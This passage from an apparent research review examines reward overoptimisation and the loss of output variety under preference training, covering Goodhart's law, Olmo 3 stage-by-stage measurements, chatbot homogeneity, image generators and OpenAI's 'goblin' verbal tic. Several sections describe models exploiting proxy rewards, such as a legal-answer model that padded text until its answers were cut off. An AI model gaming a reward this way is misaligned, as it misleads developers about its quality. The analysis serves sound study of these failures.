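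Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, measured how the peak depends on the amount of data. They used a gold model with 70 billion parameters and trained proxies on between 600 and 300,000 comparisons. The best achievable true gain grew roughly with the square root of the logarithm of the number of comparisons, a term that rises by only 40 percent across that 500-fold range. Their theory implies that the permitted KL divergence should grow with the logarithm of the number of comparisons, since a smaller limit wastes information and a larger one risks overoptimisation.

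Reddy M and Karmakar reproduced the rise and fall on tasks where the true score can be computed exactly. Each task hides a program made of four simple arithmetic steps, and a candidate program's true score is the share of eight test cases it gets right. Their deliberately shallow proxy predicted this score from a program's length and from how often each step and each pair of adjacent steps appeared. With one random candidate, the average true score was 0.079. When the proxy chose among more candidates, the true score of its choices peaked near 512 candidates and fell to 0.104 at 2,048. Choosing candidates by running them instead raised the true score steadily to 0.831.

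In a second test with about ten billion possible programs, the true score of the proxy's choices levelled off instead of falling. In a separate experiment with reinforcement learning on a language model, the proxy score rose while the true score fell by 90 percent.

Maier, Maier and David (2025), in *Take Goodhart Seriously*, argue that the strong case is plausibly the default for general-purpose AI, because the milder cases require narrow conditions that real errors are unlikely to meet. They also argue that nobody can locate the breaking point in advance, and conclude that developers need to limit optimisation. The experiments only partly support this argument. Gao and colleagues predicted the course of a decline, and real reward scores look light-tailed. But those predictions relied on a gold score that developers of real chatbots don't have, so the claim that nobody can locate the breaking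 point is stronger than the claim that the strong case is the default.

### A decline that a better judge would see

In all these experiments, the outputs themselves get worse. Sahoo and Shenk (2026) give an extreme example in *Better Call Reward*. They trained the language model Qwen3-8B with a reward for citations, legal jargon and length. Its accuracy on 320 yes-or-no legal questions fell from 50 percent to 7 percent, mainly because the share of responses that included an answer in the required form fell from 90 percent to 11 percent. The reward favoured responses longer than the 256-token limit, so the model kept writing until it hit the limit, and the answer, which was meant to come last, was cut off.

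A lawyer who read one of these responses would notice that it never answered the question. If that lawyer had supplied the scores, training would not have rewarded such responses. The gold model in Gao's curves and the test cases for the arithmetic programs also detect the decline one output at a time. In overoptimisation, a better judge of single outputs would notice the problem, and training on that judge's scores would reduce it.

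Loss of variety can occur even with a perfect judge. Suppose that a bedtime story about a lighthouse is truly worth 8.1 and one about a fox is worth 8, and that the reward model gives exactly those scores. Suppose also that parents as a group want variety, so the full goal is

average quality + (1 − repeat chance)

where the repeat chance is again the probability that two answers match. A model that tells each story half the time has an average quality of 8.05 and a repeat chance of 0.5, so it reaches 8.55 on the full goal. A model that always tells the lighthouse story has an average quality of 8.1 and a repeat chance of 1, so it reaches 8.1. Moving from the first model to the second raises the proxy by 0.05 and lowers the goal by 0.45. A judge who checked every story would find no mistake in any score.

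The equation M = G + ξ still describes this, provided the options are policies and not single stories. The error ξ is then the missing variety term with its sign reversed, and it rises from −0.5 to 0 as the model narrows. For single stories, the error is zero throughout.

This also limits what the overoptimisation curves can show. Gao's gold model scores one answer at a time, so a thousand different answers would get the same average score as one answer repeated a thousand times, if all were of equal quality. Gao and colleagues acknowledged that their design could not capture a related gap, between the labels and what people really want. If people want variety, a policy's usefulness may start to fall before its gold score peaks.

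### When the missing term falls and when it drifts

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021), in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, studied goals with missing terms in general. In their model, a person cares about several attributes, but the proxy includes only some of them. All the attributes draw on a shared resource, so when it runs out, raising one means lowering another. They proved that if optimisation settles on a final state, every omitted attribute ends at its minimum. If an omitted attribute were still above its minimum, the optimiser could lower it further to raise one in the proxy.

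Their worked example is a recommendation system with four attributes: advertising revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and community well-being. Usefulness is the sum of the four, and the sum of their squares can't exceed 100. Revenue is easy to measure, engagement quality and diversity are harder, and well-being is extremely hard. The designers include only revenue and engagement quality in the proxy.

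Suppose revenue and engagement start at 1 each, diversity and well-being start at 7 each, and none of them can fall below zero. As the system shifts resources to revenue and engagement, usefulness rises from 16 to 20, when all four attributes are at 5. It then falls to 14.1, when revenue and engagement are both about 7.07 and the other two are zero. The proxy rises throughout, from 2 to 14.1. This is the same shape as Gao's curves, although this example has no measurement error.

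For a chatbot, the shared resource is probability, which must add up to one. If one story scores higher than the other, optimisation reduces variety by shifting probability from the lower-scoring story to the higher-scoring one, and a KL penalty of the usual strength does little to prevent this.

When two stories have exactly the same score, dropping one of them gains nothing. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell distinguish between an efficient optimiser, which lowers an omitted attribute only when this helps the proxy, and a worst-case one, which may destroy it for almost no benefit. An efficient optimiser would not change the mix of tied stories. But the score doesn't reward keeping the mix either, so it can drift with the accidents of training. This drift can reduce variety as much as optimisation pressure does. In GX-Chen's runs with equal rewards for 1 and 2, the model nearly always settled on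 one number.

A proxy can reasonably omit some attributes. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell define an attribute's sensitivity as how much usefulness would increase if a little more of the shared resource went to it. They prove that an efficient optimiser increases overall usefulness, at least for small changes, if the proxy contains the attributes with the highest sensitivities at the time. This suggests why early preference training could ignore variety and still help. When many of a model's answers were poor, quality mattered most. As answers improve and grow more alike, adding variety becomes more valuable than improving quality further, and a proxy that omits variety is no longer a sensible choice.

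### Is the loss of variety Goodhart's law?

There is a good case that the loss of variety is an instance of Goodhart's law. Manheim and Garrabrant's scheme covers cases where a goal depends on several factors but the metric relates to only some of them. They class such a case as regressional if the missing factor behaves like the error people already expected, and as extremal if it doesn't. The loss of variety seems closer to extremal. While a model's answers are still of mixed quality, a higher average score mostly means it gives fewer bad ones. Near the optimum, the only way left to raise the average is to drop good answers in favour of slightly better ones. Goodhart's original wording fits too, since developers observed that models with higher scores were more useful, and that regularity can break down once they train for the score.

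The argument against counting the loss of variety as a case of Goodhart's law is that no measurement has failed. A perfect judge's scores match the quality of single outputs exactly, both before and after training, and they never measured variety. The developer left variety out of the objective, which engineers would call misspecification. *Some Comments on “Goodhart Taxonomy”*, a response to the four-part scheme, objects that even the regressional variant doesn't seem to be what the original law was about, and that any natural definition that includes it is very broad. A definition that also covered omitted goals would be broader still.

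The two readings differ over what the score is supposed to measure. The score remains an accurate measure of single outputs. But developers also use average scores to compare models and decide when to stop training, and the average stops tracking the goal when used this way. The first reading therefore better describes what happens during training, as long as readers don't take its name to mean that the scores of single outputs must be wrong.

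That mistake would matter in practice, because the usual remedies for overoptimisation are larger reward models and more comparisons, which make the scores more accurate. By the reasoning of Aouad and colleagues, a developer with better data can also justify moving further from the reference model, which puts still more probability on the top-scoring answers. A remedy for overoptimisation can therefore make the loss of variety worse. Stopping early helps with both problems but gives up some of the quality improvement that the better scores made possible.

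## What experiments have measured: quality against variety

The formulas predict that training on raters' choices will make a model's outputs more alike. Experiments show that finished chatbots do give much less varied answers than the pretrained models they came from. But in Olmo 3, a family of openly published language models, most of the variety was lost before preference training, while the models were learning to imitate example answers.

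### Measures of variety

Most experiments sample several outputs for the same prompt and compare them in pairs. To compare meanings, researchers use an embedding model, which turns each text into a list of numbers so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists. The cosine similarity of two lists, treated as vectors, is 1 if they point in the same direction and about 0 if they are unrelated. The distance between two texts is one minus this similarity, and the average distance over all pairs measures how varied the outputs are.

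Other measures count distinct word sequences. If a model keeps writing "bright and bold", the phrase counts only once. Longer outputs contain more sequences, so Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026), in *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?*, divide the count by the number they would expect from random draws:

U / (V·(1 − (1 − 1/V)^T))

Here U is the number of distinct sequences, T is the total number of sequences and V is the size of the model's vocabulary. The two kinds of measure can give different results, since a model can tell one plot in many ways using different words.

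The Vendi score expresses variety as an effective number of different outputs. To calculate it for K outputs, researchers put the similarity of every pair into a K-by-K table and divide each entry by K. They then find the table's eigenvalues, a set of K numbers that add up to one and show how the outputs spread over independent directions. Writing these numbers as λ, the score is

exp(−Σ λ log λ)

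It equals 1 if all the outputs are identical and K if they are all unrelated.

Suppose a model writes four bedtime stories, two identical ones about a lighthouse and two identical ones about a fox, and a lighthouse story has no similarity to a fox story. The eigenvalues are 0.5, 0.5, 0 and 0, and the Vendi score is 2. With three identical lighthouse stories and one fox story, the eigenvalues are 0.75, 0.25, 0 and 0, and the score drops to 1.75. The average distance also falls, from 0.67 to 0.5.

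Real stories written for the same prompt always have something in common, which lowers the score. Sixteen stories that each have a similarity of 0.8 to all the others would score only about 2.7, even though no two are the same. The score is therefore useful for comparing models but not for counting plots.

### Where Olmo 3 lost its variety

In an early study, *Understanding the effects of RLHF on LLM generalisation and diversity* (2023), Kirk, Mediratta and colleagues found that RLHF made a model's outputs for one prompt more alike and also reduced the differences between its outputs for different prompts. Later researchers disagreed about which stage of training was responsible. Karouzos and colleagues report that some attributed the loss to DPO in stories, others to the reward stage in creative tasks, and others to SFT in reasoning.

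Researchers can look for the training stage responsible for the loss of variety in Olmo 3, because its developers publish the training data and a copy of the model from every stage. Karouzos and colleagues tested 13 of these copies, each with about 7 billion parameters, on 15 tasks, including summaries, code, mathematics, stories and questions about contested values. Each task usually had 500 prompts, and they drew 16 outputs per prompt from every model, using the same sampling settings throughout. Some of the models write out their reasoning before they answer. The researchers removed it, so the scores cover only the final answers.

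All the copies descend from one base model, by three routes:

- The Think models learned to reason step by step by imitating about 2.3 million examples from two other models, QwQ-32B and DeepSeek-R1. They then went through DPO and reinforcement learning.
- The Instruct models started from the Think model as it stood after imitation. They imitated another 2.2 million examples without the reasoning, from a wider range of sources that included several GPT models, and then also went through DPO and reinforcement learning.
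- The RL-Zero models skipped imitation and DPO and went straight from the base model to reinforcement learning.

The table shows how much the average distance between embeddings changed at each stage, as a percentage of the base model's distance, averaged over all 15 tasks.

| Models | Imitation (SFT) | DPO | Reinforcement learning | Variety left at the end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Think | −62 | −4 | +4 | 38% |
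| Instruct | −38 | −23 | −5 | 34% |
| RL-Zero | none | none | −7 | 93% |

For both Think and Instruct, imitation caused the largest loss of variety. Karouzos and colleagues attribute Think's steep fall to its two teachers, whose answers covered only a narrow range. The Instruct results support this explanation, because training on more sources restored a median 40 percent of the variety that Think had lost. But the Instruct examples also had a different format, and retraining a narrowed model may have its own effects, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of the number of teachers. The broader data also seems to have delayed the loss more than prevented it, since Instruct ended with slightly less variety than Think.

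Preference training removed more variety on some tasks than it did on average. In the Instruct models, DPO removed more variety than imitation did on six of the 15 tasks. On XSum, a set of news articles to summarise, the average distance was 0.45 in the base model, 0.28 after imitation and 0.08 after DPO. The Think models were already down to 0.09 after imitation, so DPO had little left to remove. Reinforcement learning had a small average effect, but on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, it reduced the Instruct model's variety by an amount equal to 37 percent of the base model's.

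The RL-Zero models kept most of their variety even though their training had no KL penalty. This fits the earlier result for tied rewards, which don't push the model to drop any correct answer. But they improved much less than Instruct and Think. They solved 50 to 61 percent of the GSM8K problems on the first attempt, compared with 56 percent for the base model, 80 percent for Instruct and 93 percent for Think. The RL-Zero models may have stayed varied partly because training changed them so little.

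Karouzos and colleagues also tested whether reasoning before answering made Think's answers alike. They forced the models to answer directly and concluded that this did not restore variety. Their figures support this for most tasks, including mathematics and contested questions, but on the three summarising tasks the average distance roughly doubled, from 0.16 to 0.32 in one case. Quality fell sharply on at least one of these tasks, so some of the added variety may have come from bad summaries.

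### Better stories with less between them

The conflict between quality and variety was sharpest in story writing. The base model's 16 stories per prompt had an average Vendi score of 6.9, the highest for any task. The finished Think and Instruct models both scored about 2.6. Yet an AI judge, GPT-4.1 mini, chose their stories over the base model's more than 97 percent of the time.

Imitation again accounted for most of the loss of variety: nearly nine tenths in Think and almost four fifths in Instruct. The average distance between stories was 0.54 in the base model. After imitation it fell to 0.24 in Think and 0.28 in Instruct, and both finished at about 0.20.

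A developer who counted distinct word sequences would have reached the opposite conclusion, because the variety of Think's stories rose from 0.23 to 0.80 on that measure. Karouzos and colleagues found the same pattern in other open-ended tasks and concluded that the trained models vary their wording but say much the same thing.

A fourth measure complicates this conclusion. Karouzos and colleagues used a classifier that estimates whether one text implies or contradicts another. Outputs that imply each other score near 0, unrelated ones about 1, and contradictory ones higher. The base model's stories scored 1.16, Think's 1.12 and Instruct's 1.02. The trained models' stories still differed in what happened in them, even though their embeddings were much closer together than the base model's.

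The 97 percent win rate also needs careful interpretation. A base model has learned only to continue text, so it is a weak opponent for a model that has learned to follow requests. Karouzos and colleagues treat the AI judge's results as supplementary, because such judges have known limitations in assessing creative writing. The judge also compared single stories, so it could not penalise a trained model for writing 16 similar ones. The RL-Zero models kept nearly all the base model's variety in this task but won only about half of their comparisons with it, as one would expect, since their rewards had nothing to do with storytelling.

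### Fewer mistakes or fewer good answers

When a model stops making mistakes, its outputs usually become less varied, because wrong answers often differ from right ones and from each other. To separate this effect from a loss of variety among correct answers, Karouzos and colleagues used six tasks with answers that a program can check. They measured the average distance among all 16 outputs, then among only the correct ones. If the first distance falls by 0.20 after training and the second by 0.12, they attribute 60 percent of the loss to reduced variety among correct answers and the rest to the removal of errors.

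Genuine narrowing made up about 83 percent of the loss when the task was to follow checkable instructions, between 57 and 64 percent for mathematics, 38 percent on one set of programming problems, and under 10 percent on another. Researchers who call the loss of variety harmful and those who see it as only quality control can therefore both be right, for different tasks. Stories have no answer key, so nobody can divide the fall from 6.9 to 2.6 in this way.

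Narrowing can have a practical drawback even in mathematics. A common way to improve accuracy is to sample many answers and choose the most frequent one. With 16 samples, this raised the base model's accuracy on GSM8K by 24 percentage points, but Think's by only 0.4. Think gained little mostly because it was already right 93 percent of the time, but also because its answers were so similar that the extra ones added little information. On HumanEval, a set of programming problems, Think solved 88 percent at the first attempt and Instruct 81 percent. But when each model had 16 attempts, Instruct solved 98 percent and Think 96.

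Majority voting lowered the accuracy of every model on TruthfulQA, which consists of questions that tend to elicit a popular misconception.

Shypula, Li and colleagues (2025) give the main evidence that preference training can increase useful variety. In *Evaluating the diversity and quality of LLM generated content*, they count variety only among outputs that are good enough. Fortier, Chen and West (2026), in *Is Convergence Inevitable?*, summarise the result as showing that preference-tuned models can do better than both base models and models trained only by imitation once quality is taken into account.

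A trained model can be less varied overall than its base model and still offer more kinds of good answer. Suppose the base model gives 16 different answers, of which four are good, and the trained model gives 16 good answers of six kinds. A user who throws away bad answers is better off with the trained model, which offers six kinds of good answer instead of four.

This effect did not make up for the loss of variety in the Olmo 3 models on GSM8K. The base model got about half of its 16 answers right, and the correct answers had a Vendi score of 1.7. Think and Instruct each got about 15 right, but their correct answers were slightly less varied, with a score of no more than 1.6. Whether preference training adds to useful variety therefore seems to depend on the task and on how many of the base model's answers were good.

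### Repetition within one chatbot and between chatbots

Open-ended requests from real users are a better guide to everyday use than test problems. In the Infinity-Chat project described earlier, Jiang and colleagues measured how often chatbots repeat themselves on such requests. Their main results cover 25 models that each answered 100 requests 50 times. In 79 percent of cases, the average similarity between a model's answers to the same request was above 0.8, and in 44 percent it was above 0.9.

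The sampling settings allowed a fair amount of variety. The temperature was 1.0, which leaves the model's probabilities unchanged. But the program drew only from the most likely tokens that together held 90 percent of the probability, so some of each policy's rarer answers had little or no chance of appearing.

Different models also gave similar answers. The average similarity between two models' answers ranged from 0.71 to 0.82. When asked to describe a range of iPhone cases, DeepSeek-V3 and GPT-4o both used the phrase "Elevate your iPhone with our". Two versions of the Qwen model wrote identical mottos for a page about success and wealth, though models from the same developer are more likely to match than models from rival developers.

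These numbers are hard to interpret without a baseline. Jiang and colleagues report that random pairs of answers have a similarity between 0.1 and 0.2, but most of these pairs answer different requests. In the October 2026 revision of their paper, they add that this range only gives a sense of the scale and is not a baseline for answers to the same request.

In *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026) searched the answers that Jiang's team had collected from 43 models for pairs that respond to the same request with different ideas, such as "time is a river" and "time is a thief". When an AI labelled the main idea of each answer, pairs with different ideas had a median similarity of 0.70, and 20 percent of them were above 0.8. When the researchers grouped the answers by their embeddings instead, the median was 0.72, and 32 percent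 were above 0.8.

A similarity of 0.8 therefore doesn't prove that two answers share an idea. But ordinary pairs of answers to the same request scored above 0.8 two to three times as often as pairs with different ideas, so some of the repetition is real.

Labeling the idea in each answer gives clearer evidence than similarity scores. Schaeffer and colleagues asked 15 newer models for 50 metaphors about time each, and had an AI record what each answer compared time to. A river appeared in 80.5 percent of the answers. In the 2,150 answers from Jiang's 43 models, it appeared in 90.2 percent. Jiang's team had described two clusters, one about a river and one about a weaver, but weaving appeared in only 3.3 percent of those answers and was one of many rare ideas. Time was an extreme example, among the least varied of the 12 topics that Schaeffer's team tried.

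Nobody knows how often people would choose the river comparison. It goes back at least to the Greek philosopher Heraclitus, so a model that uses it constantly might be reproducing a human habit. Schaeffer and colleagues tried to collect human answers to three prompts from crowdworkers, but did not use the answers because they suspected that AI had written most of them.

### Similar ideas in different words

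Qiu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens*, tested whether chatbots are as alike as embeddings suggest. They collected at least 30 answers from each of 18 models to each of 279 open-ended requests, and compared them on 25 measures that included meaning, wording, grammar, layout and tone. For each measure they calculated

N = (D_random − D_between) / (D_random − D_within)

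D_within is the average distance between two answers by the same model, D_between is the distance between answers by different models to the same request, and D_random is the distance between answers picked at random from all requests and models. N is 1 if answers by different models are no further apart than answers by the same model, and 0 if they are as far apart as random answers.

Of the 25 measures, embeddings had the highest N, at 0.905. N was 0.505 and 0.341 for two measures of shared wording, 0.242 for the use of headings, 0.115 for how answers open and 0.101 for how they close. A user who switches chatbots is therefore likely to find similar ideas in different words and a different layout.

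The embedding score has the same weakness as the Infinity-Chat baseline, because random pairs mostly answer different requests, which is enough to put them far apart. The underlying distances were 0.101 within a model and 0.176 between models, so answers by different models were still 74 percent further apart than answers by the same model. Qiu and colleagues recommend using N only to rank the measures against each other.

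They also tested embeddings against human judgement. Eight people rated the similarity of 90 pairs of answers, with three ratings for each pair. Ratings of similarity in meaning correlated at 0.42 with embedding similarity, but at 0.61 with a method that matches the answers sentence by sentence. Ratings of similarity in form correlated at only 0.14 with embedding similarity, too weak to distinguish from chance in a sample of this size. This is a reason for caution about every result in this field that relies on embeddings alone, including those for Olmo 3.

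Qiu and colleagues then compared models from 2024, 2025 and 2026 in five families. Each model's own answers became more alike over this period. The distance between them changed clearly on 22 of the 25 measures and fell on 17 of those. The distance between different models' answers changed clearly on 21 measures and grew on 14 of those. But the direction depended on the measure, as different models' answers moved 10 percent closer together by embeddings and 9.6 percent further apart by sentence matching.

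These models were small or medium-sized, and their size and design changed from year to year, so the trends can't be traced to any one cause. They are still evidence against the simple claim that all chatbots are becoming alike. But each chatbot's own answers have become more repetitive, which affects people who always use the same one.

### Image generators trained on people's choices

Image generators allow a more direct test of human preferences, because several of their reward models learned from people's choices between pictures. *Beyond the Dirac Delta* (2026) describes two of these models. HPSv2 learned from about 434,000 images arranged in pairs, with a single person judging each pair. PickScore learned from the choices of people who typed their own prompts into a web application and picked the better of two images or declared a tie.

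In *Taming Preference Mode Collapse via Directional Decoupling Alignment in Diffusion Reinforcement Learning*, Chen, Hu and colleagues (2025) used HPS-v2.1, a reward model from the same family, to train the image generator FLUX. The table compares the original FLUX with versions trained using three existing methods.

| Measure | FLUX | DanceGRPO | Flow-GRPO | SRPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reward score | 0.310 | 0.361 | 0.367 | 0.296 |
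| Likeness between faces (lower means more varied) | 0.280 | 0.348 | 0.391 | 0.259 |
| Range of artistic styles | 0.179 | 0.130 | 0.044 | 0.234 |
| Spread of layouts | 0.563 | 0.488 | 0.389 | 0.580 |
| Variation in light and tone | 0.408 | 0.259 | 0.168 | 0.352 |

DanceGRPO and Flow-GRPO raised the reward score but reduced variety on all four measures. Flow-GRPO reached the highest reward and lost the most variety, including three quarters of the range of styles. SRPO used the same reward model and did better than the original FLUX on three of the four measures. But its reward score ended below the original FLUX's, so it doesn't show that a developer can raise the score and keep variety. Chen's own method, which corrects a bias in the reward model, is a better example because it raised the score to 0.343 and did better than FLUX on all four measures of variety.

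Unlike the tests for text, the test that Chen and colleagues used asks for something specific in each of its 3,200 prompts, such as a particular kind of face, style, layout or lighting. It measures how much of that range the model delivers. A user who asks for a black-and-white picture and gets a glossy colour one can see the failure in a single image. DanceGRPO and Flow-GRPO also lowered FLUX's score on a separate test of whether images match their prompts, from 0.66 to 0.52. Much of this is therefore ordinary overoptimisation as well as a loss of variety.

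Other researchers compare images made for the same prompt, for instance by the average distance between their embeddings. *Diffusion Fine-Tuning via Reparameterized Policy Gradient of the Soft Q-Function* (2025) uses such measures and notes that earlier work often found images becoming both unrecognisable and alike.

In *Learning Noise Optimization for Reward Alignment in Few-Step Generative Models*, Kim, Kim and Ye (2026) adjusted the random noise that an image generator turns into a picture. They left the generator unchanged and trained a small addition to make the adjustments, with a penalty for large ones. This raised the PickScore of a generator called SDXL-Turbo from 21.9 to 22.7. They tracked the variety of images for the same prompt throughout training and found no sign that the method reduced it.

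The two results are compatible because DanceGRPO and Flow-GRPO changed the generator, while Kim and colleagues only chose better starting points for an unchanged one. Variety did fall slightly when Kim and colleagues applied their method to protein structures. The experiments suggest that training on a reward learned from people can cause a severe loss of variety in images, but that the size of the loss depends on how much the method can change the model.

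### How much comes from pooled preferences

For text, the evidence points to several causes of lost variety. Fortier and colleagues repeated the Infinity-Chat measurement at each stage of training for four models, two from the Olmo 3 family and two from Tülu 3. After imitation, responses to most requests already had an average similarity above 0.7. DPO and reinforcement learning raised it only modestly. The requests that produced the most repetition after imitation were nearly the same as those that produced the most at the end of training.

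Fortier and colleagues then tested whether the imitation data had caused the models' repetition. They trained a base model, Llama 3.1 8B, on 950 general examples and 30 metaphors, none of which concerned the five test topics or used the comparisons they expected to see. The trained model still clearly favoured one comparison for four of the topics. It must have acquired this preference in pretraining, and learning the format of an answer was enough to bring it out.

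The effect of adding one new example depended heavily on what the model already favoured. When the example used the model's favourite comparison for a topic, that comparison appeared in 48 to 92 percent of its metaphors. When it used the sixth most common one, the share was 1 to 12 percent. A single food metaphor, such as time as a sandwich, had no effect, but five to seven copies of a food metaphor about time were enough for the model to learn it. Fortier and colleagues' conclusion that imitation can amplify a preference but not introduce one is therefore too strong.

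The researchers could also produce the repetition without any further training. Base models continued the words "Here is a metaphor about time" in varied ways. When the researchers put a cheerful assistant's greeting before those words, Llama compared time to a river in 87 percent of its answers, and the base versions of Olmo 3 and Qwen3 compared it to a thief in 85 and 76 percent. The effect was weaker for other topics. For hope, no model used its most common comparison more than about a third of the time.

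This helps to explain why base models look so varied in the Olmo 3 results. A base model has learned from many kinds of writer, and a plain prompt doesn't specify which kind to imitate. Training the model to answer as a helpful assistant does specify this, which removes much of the variety at once. But the experiments with metaphors cover only one small task, so they can't show how much of the variety lost in stories or summaries has this cause.

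Preference training does add to the loss. In the Olmo 3 Instruct models, DPO removed 23 percent of the base model's variety. Qiu and colleagues also found that it made different models more alike. They compared Olmo 3 with Tülu 3 at matching stages, and the average embedding distance between the two fell from 0.252 after imitation to 0.172 after DPO and 0.164 after reinforcement learning. Measures of sentence matching and shared wording showed the same trend. Both models come from the Allen Institute for AI, so they may have more in common than models from competing companies.

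None of this measures the effect of human raters. Karouzos and colleagues describe the preference data for Olmo 3 as a mixture of pairs from a method called Delta Learning and pairs judged by a GPT model, and mention no human judges. The losses after DPO are therefore evidence about optimising for preferences in general, not about pooling the tastes of many people. They fit the earlier formulas, which apply to any source of scores.

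The split between stages could also hide some of the influence of human preferences. The Instruct models imitated answers from GPT models, which had learned from human raters. If that training had narrowed the GPT models' answers, Olmo 3 would have copied the narrower range, and the loss would show up under imitation.

The image experiments come closest to testing pooled human judgement, because the reward was based on people's choices. But the researchers compared training methods, not ways of combining raters' choices. To measure the effect of pooling, researchers would have to train copies of one model on the same number of comparisons, with some copies learning from one person's choices and others from many people's, and keep everything else the same.

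## Why raters, users and company tests miss the loss

Researchers found the repetition in chatbots' answers by comparing many outputs. Raters, users and product testers usually judge one or two outputs at a time, and a single output shows very little about what a model tends to produce.

### How many outputs it takes

Suppose the phrase "bright and bold" belongs in 2 percent of short poems, and a model uses it in 6 percent. Most of the model's poems give a reader almost no evidence of this overuse, because 94 percent of them don't contain the phrase. If a reader first considers normal use and triple use equally likely, reading one poem without the phrase lowers the chance of overuse from 50 to 49 percent. Reading one with the phrase raises it to 75 percent, but the phrase may belong in that poem.

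The chance of meeting the phrase at least once in k poems is

1 − (1 − p)^k

where p is the share of poems that contain it. For 20 poems, this comes to 71 percent for the model and 33 percent at the normal rate, so one reader in three would meet the phrase even if the model had no bad habit. Meeting it twice is better evidence. About 34 percent of people who read 20 of the model's poems would do so, compared with 6 percent at the normal rate. The other two thirds of the model's readers would still have nothing to complain about.

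A reliable test needs far more poems. Statisticians often want a test to give a false alarm at most 5 percent of the time and to catch a real effect at least 80 percent of the time. Telling a 6 percent rate from a 2 percent rate to that standard takes roughly 115 poems by the usual approximation, or about 130 by an exact calculation. Rarer phrases need larger samples. If a phrase belonged in one poem in 1,000 and the model tripled that rate, the test would need about 2,400 poems by the same approximation.

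The test also works only if someone already suspects that phrase. A tester who screened 10,000 phrases this way could get up to 500 false alarms. To keep the risk of even one false alarm at 5 percent, the tester would need more than 500 poems for the original example.

The tester must also know that the normal rate is 2 percent. In *Verbal tics in frontier language models*, Wu, Li and colleagues (2026) define a verbal tic as a recurring expression that has little to do with what the text needs at that point. They say that identifying one takes repeated observations, and that a useful baseline comes from writing with a similar purpose and audience. Open-ended requests often lack such a baseline, and Schaeffer and colleagues had none when they studied metaphors about time.

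Even the model can change while someone is sampling its answers. Wu and colleagues report that the Chinese company Xiaomi released a model on September 22, 2026 and replaced it three days later, under the same name, with a version that repeated itself less. Anyone who gathered answers that week without noting the dates would have mixed answers from two models.

### Preferences too slight to notice

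Raters can favour a habit without knowing it. Juzek and Ward (2025), in *Word Overuse and Alignment in Large Language Models*, studied words such as "nuanced" and "underscore", which chatbots overuse in scientific prose. They gave two versions of Meta's Llama 3.2 the first half of 9,853 medical abstracts from 2020 and had both write the rest. One was the base model, and the other, Instruct, had also gone through preference training and other fine-tuning.

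Instruct used "nuanced" 51 times per million words, 84 times as often as the base model. At that rate, only about one in 200 abstracts of 100 words contains the word, so a rater could easily read a hundred of them without seeing it.

Juzek and Ward then recruited 400 participants from Africa and Southeast Asia to imitate the rating process, because companies often hire raters in the Global South. Each participant compared pairs of abstracts with about the same length and content, one of which contained many more of the words that Instruct uses especially often. After the researchers excluded careless participants, 52.4 percent of the remaining 4,039 ratings favoured the abstract with more of those words.

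Nobody could notice such a slight preference in their own choices, and a researcher would need about 3,400 ratings to detect it reliably. Training can still amplify it. By the earlier formula for majorities, with a neutral reference model and β = 0.1, the best policy turns a 52.4–47.6 split into 72–28. The experiment doesn't prove that this happened to Llama, since the two versions differed in more than preference training. The abstracts also differed in many words at once, so the preference for any single word is probably smaller.

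A second example is the phrase "rather than", which Zamaraeva, Gude and colleagues (2026) counted in language-processing research papers for *I would rather quit NLP than read another paper like this*. It appeared 0.13 times per 1,000 words in papers from 2019 and 0.99 times in papers from 2026, when many authors probably wrote with AI. Two of the researchers then labelled 1,000 uses as annoying or legitimate, without knowing which papers they came from. One found 1.6 percent of the 2019 uses annoying and the other found none. For the 2026 uses, the figures were 11.5 and 8.3 percent.

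About nine in ten of the newer uses therefore passed, but a 2026 paper contains eight of them on average. Zamaraeva and colleagues applied the formula above, with k as the number of uses in a paper and p as the chance that each one annoys the reader. They estimated that 51 percent of the 2026 papers contain at least one use that would annoy the first researcher and 42 percent contain at least one that would annoy the second, compared with about 1 percent of the 2019 papers.

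The two researchers seldom objected to the same sentence. Of 652 uses from 2026 papers, 116 annoyed at least one of them and only 13 annoyed both. If a sentence counted as bad only when both objected, 98 percent of the uses would pass, even though each researcher would find something annoying in about half the papers. So pooling judgements of single sentences can hide a complaint that both researchers have about the papers.

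People who compare chatbot answers seem to like the phrase "rather than". In two public datasets of human choices, answers containing it had higher odds of winning than answers without it, by 37 percent in one and 24 percent in the other, after the researchers controlled for length. Four open reward models also scored a sentence higher with its "rather than" clause than with a plain clause of the same length. In three of these models, the clause raised the score more in uses that annoyed the first researcher than in uses the same researcher found legitimate.

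Zamaraeva and colleagues conjecture that preference training spread the construction because a rater can reward it in one response but can't see the harm it does across a whole text. Their evidence is indirect. They also had Tülu 3 8B write papers after imitation training, after DPO and after reinforcement learning. The phrase was rare at every stage, and the final model used it no more than the model trained only by imitation.

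### OpenAI's goblins

OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) describes in unusual detail a habit that the company's tests missed. The company's models had begun to mention goblins, gremlins and other creatures in metaphors. One "little goblin" in an answer was harmless and could even be charming. The habit developed gradually, without the sudden drop in a test score that exposes many other faults.

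The first clear sign came in November 2025, after the launch of GPT-5.1. Users had complained that the model was too familiar in conversation, so staff were checking it for verbal tics. A safety researcher who had come across "goblin" and "gremlin" a few times asked colleagues to include both words in the check. They found that use of "goblin" in ChatGPT had risen by 175 percent since the launch, and use of "gremlin" by 52 percent. The hardest part of such a test is knowing which words to count, and in this case staff knew only because one employee remembered seeing them. Even then, "goblin" was not common enough to cause much alarm.

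A few months later, staff and users noticed a bigger increase with GPT-5.4. This time OpenAI looked at where the creatures appeared. ChatGPT let users choose a personality, and the "Nerdy" personality produced only 2.5 percent of all responses but 66.7 percent of all mentions of "goblin". Mentions per response were about 78 times as common under Nerdy as elsewhere. OpenAI reasoned that a general internet fashion would have spread more evenly.

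The instructions for Nerdy told the model to be playful and to enjoy the strangeness of the world, which explained part of the pattern. To explain the rest, staff used Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, to compare reinforcement learning outputs that contained "goblin" or "gremlin" with outputs for the same task that didn't. One reward, designed to encourage the Nerdy personality, stood out because it tended to score outputs with those words higher in 76.2 percent of the datasets that staff audited. That figure doesn't measure how large the advantage was, but the earlier formulas show that it needn't have been large.

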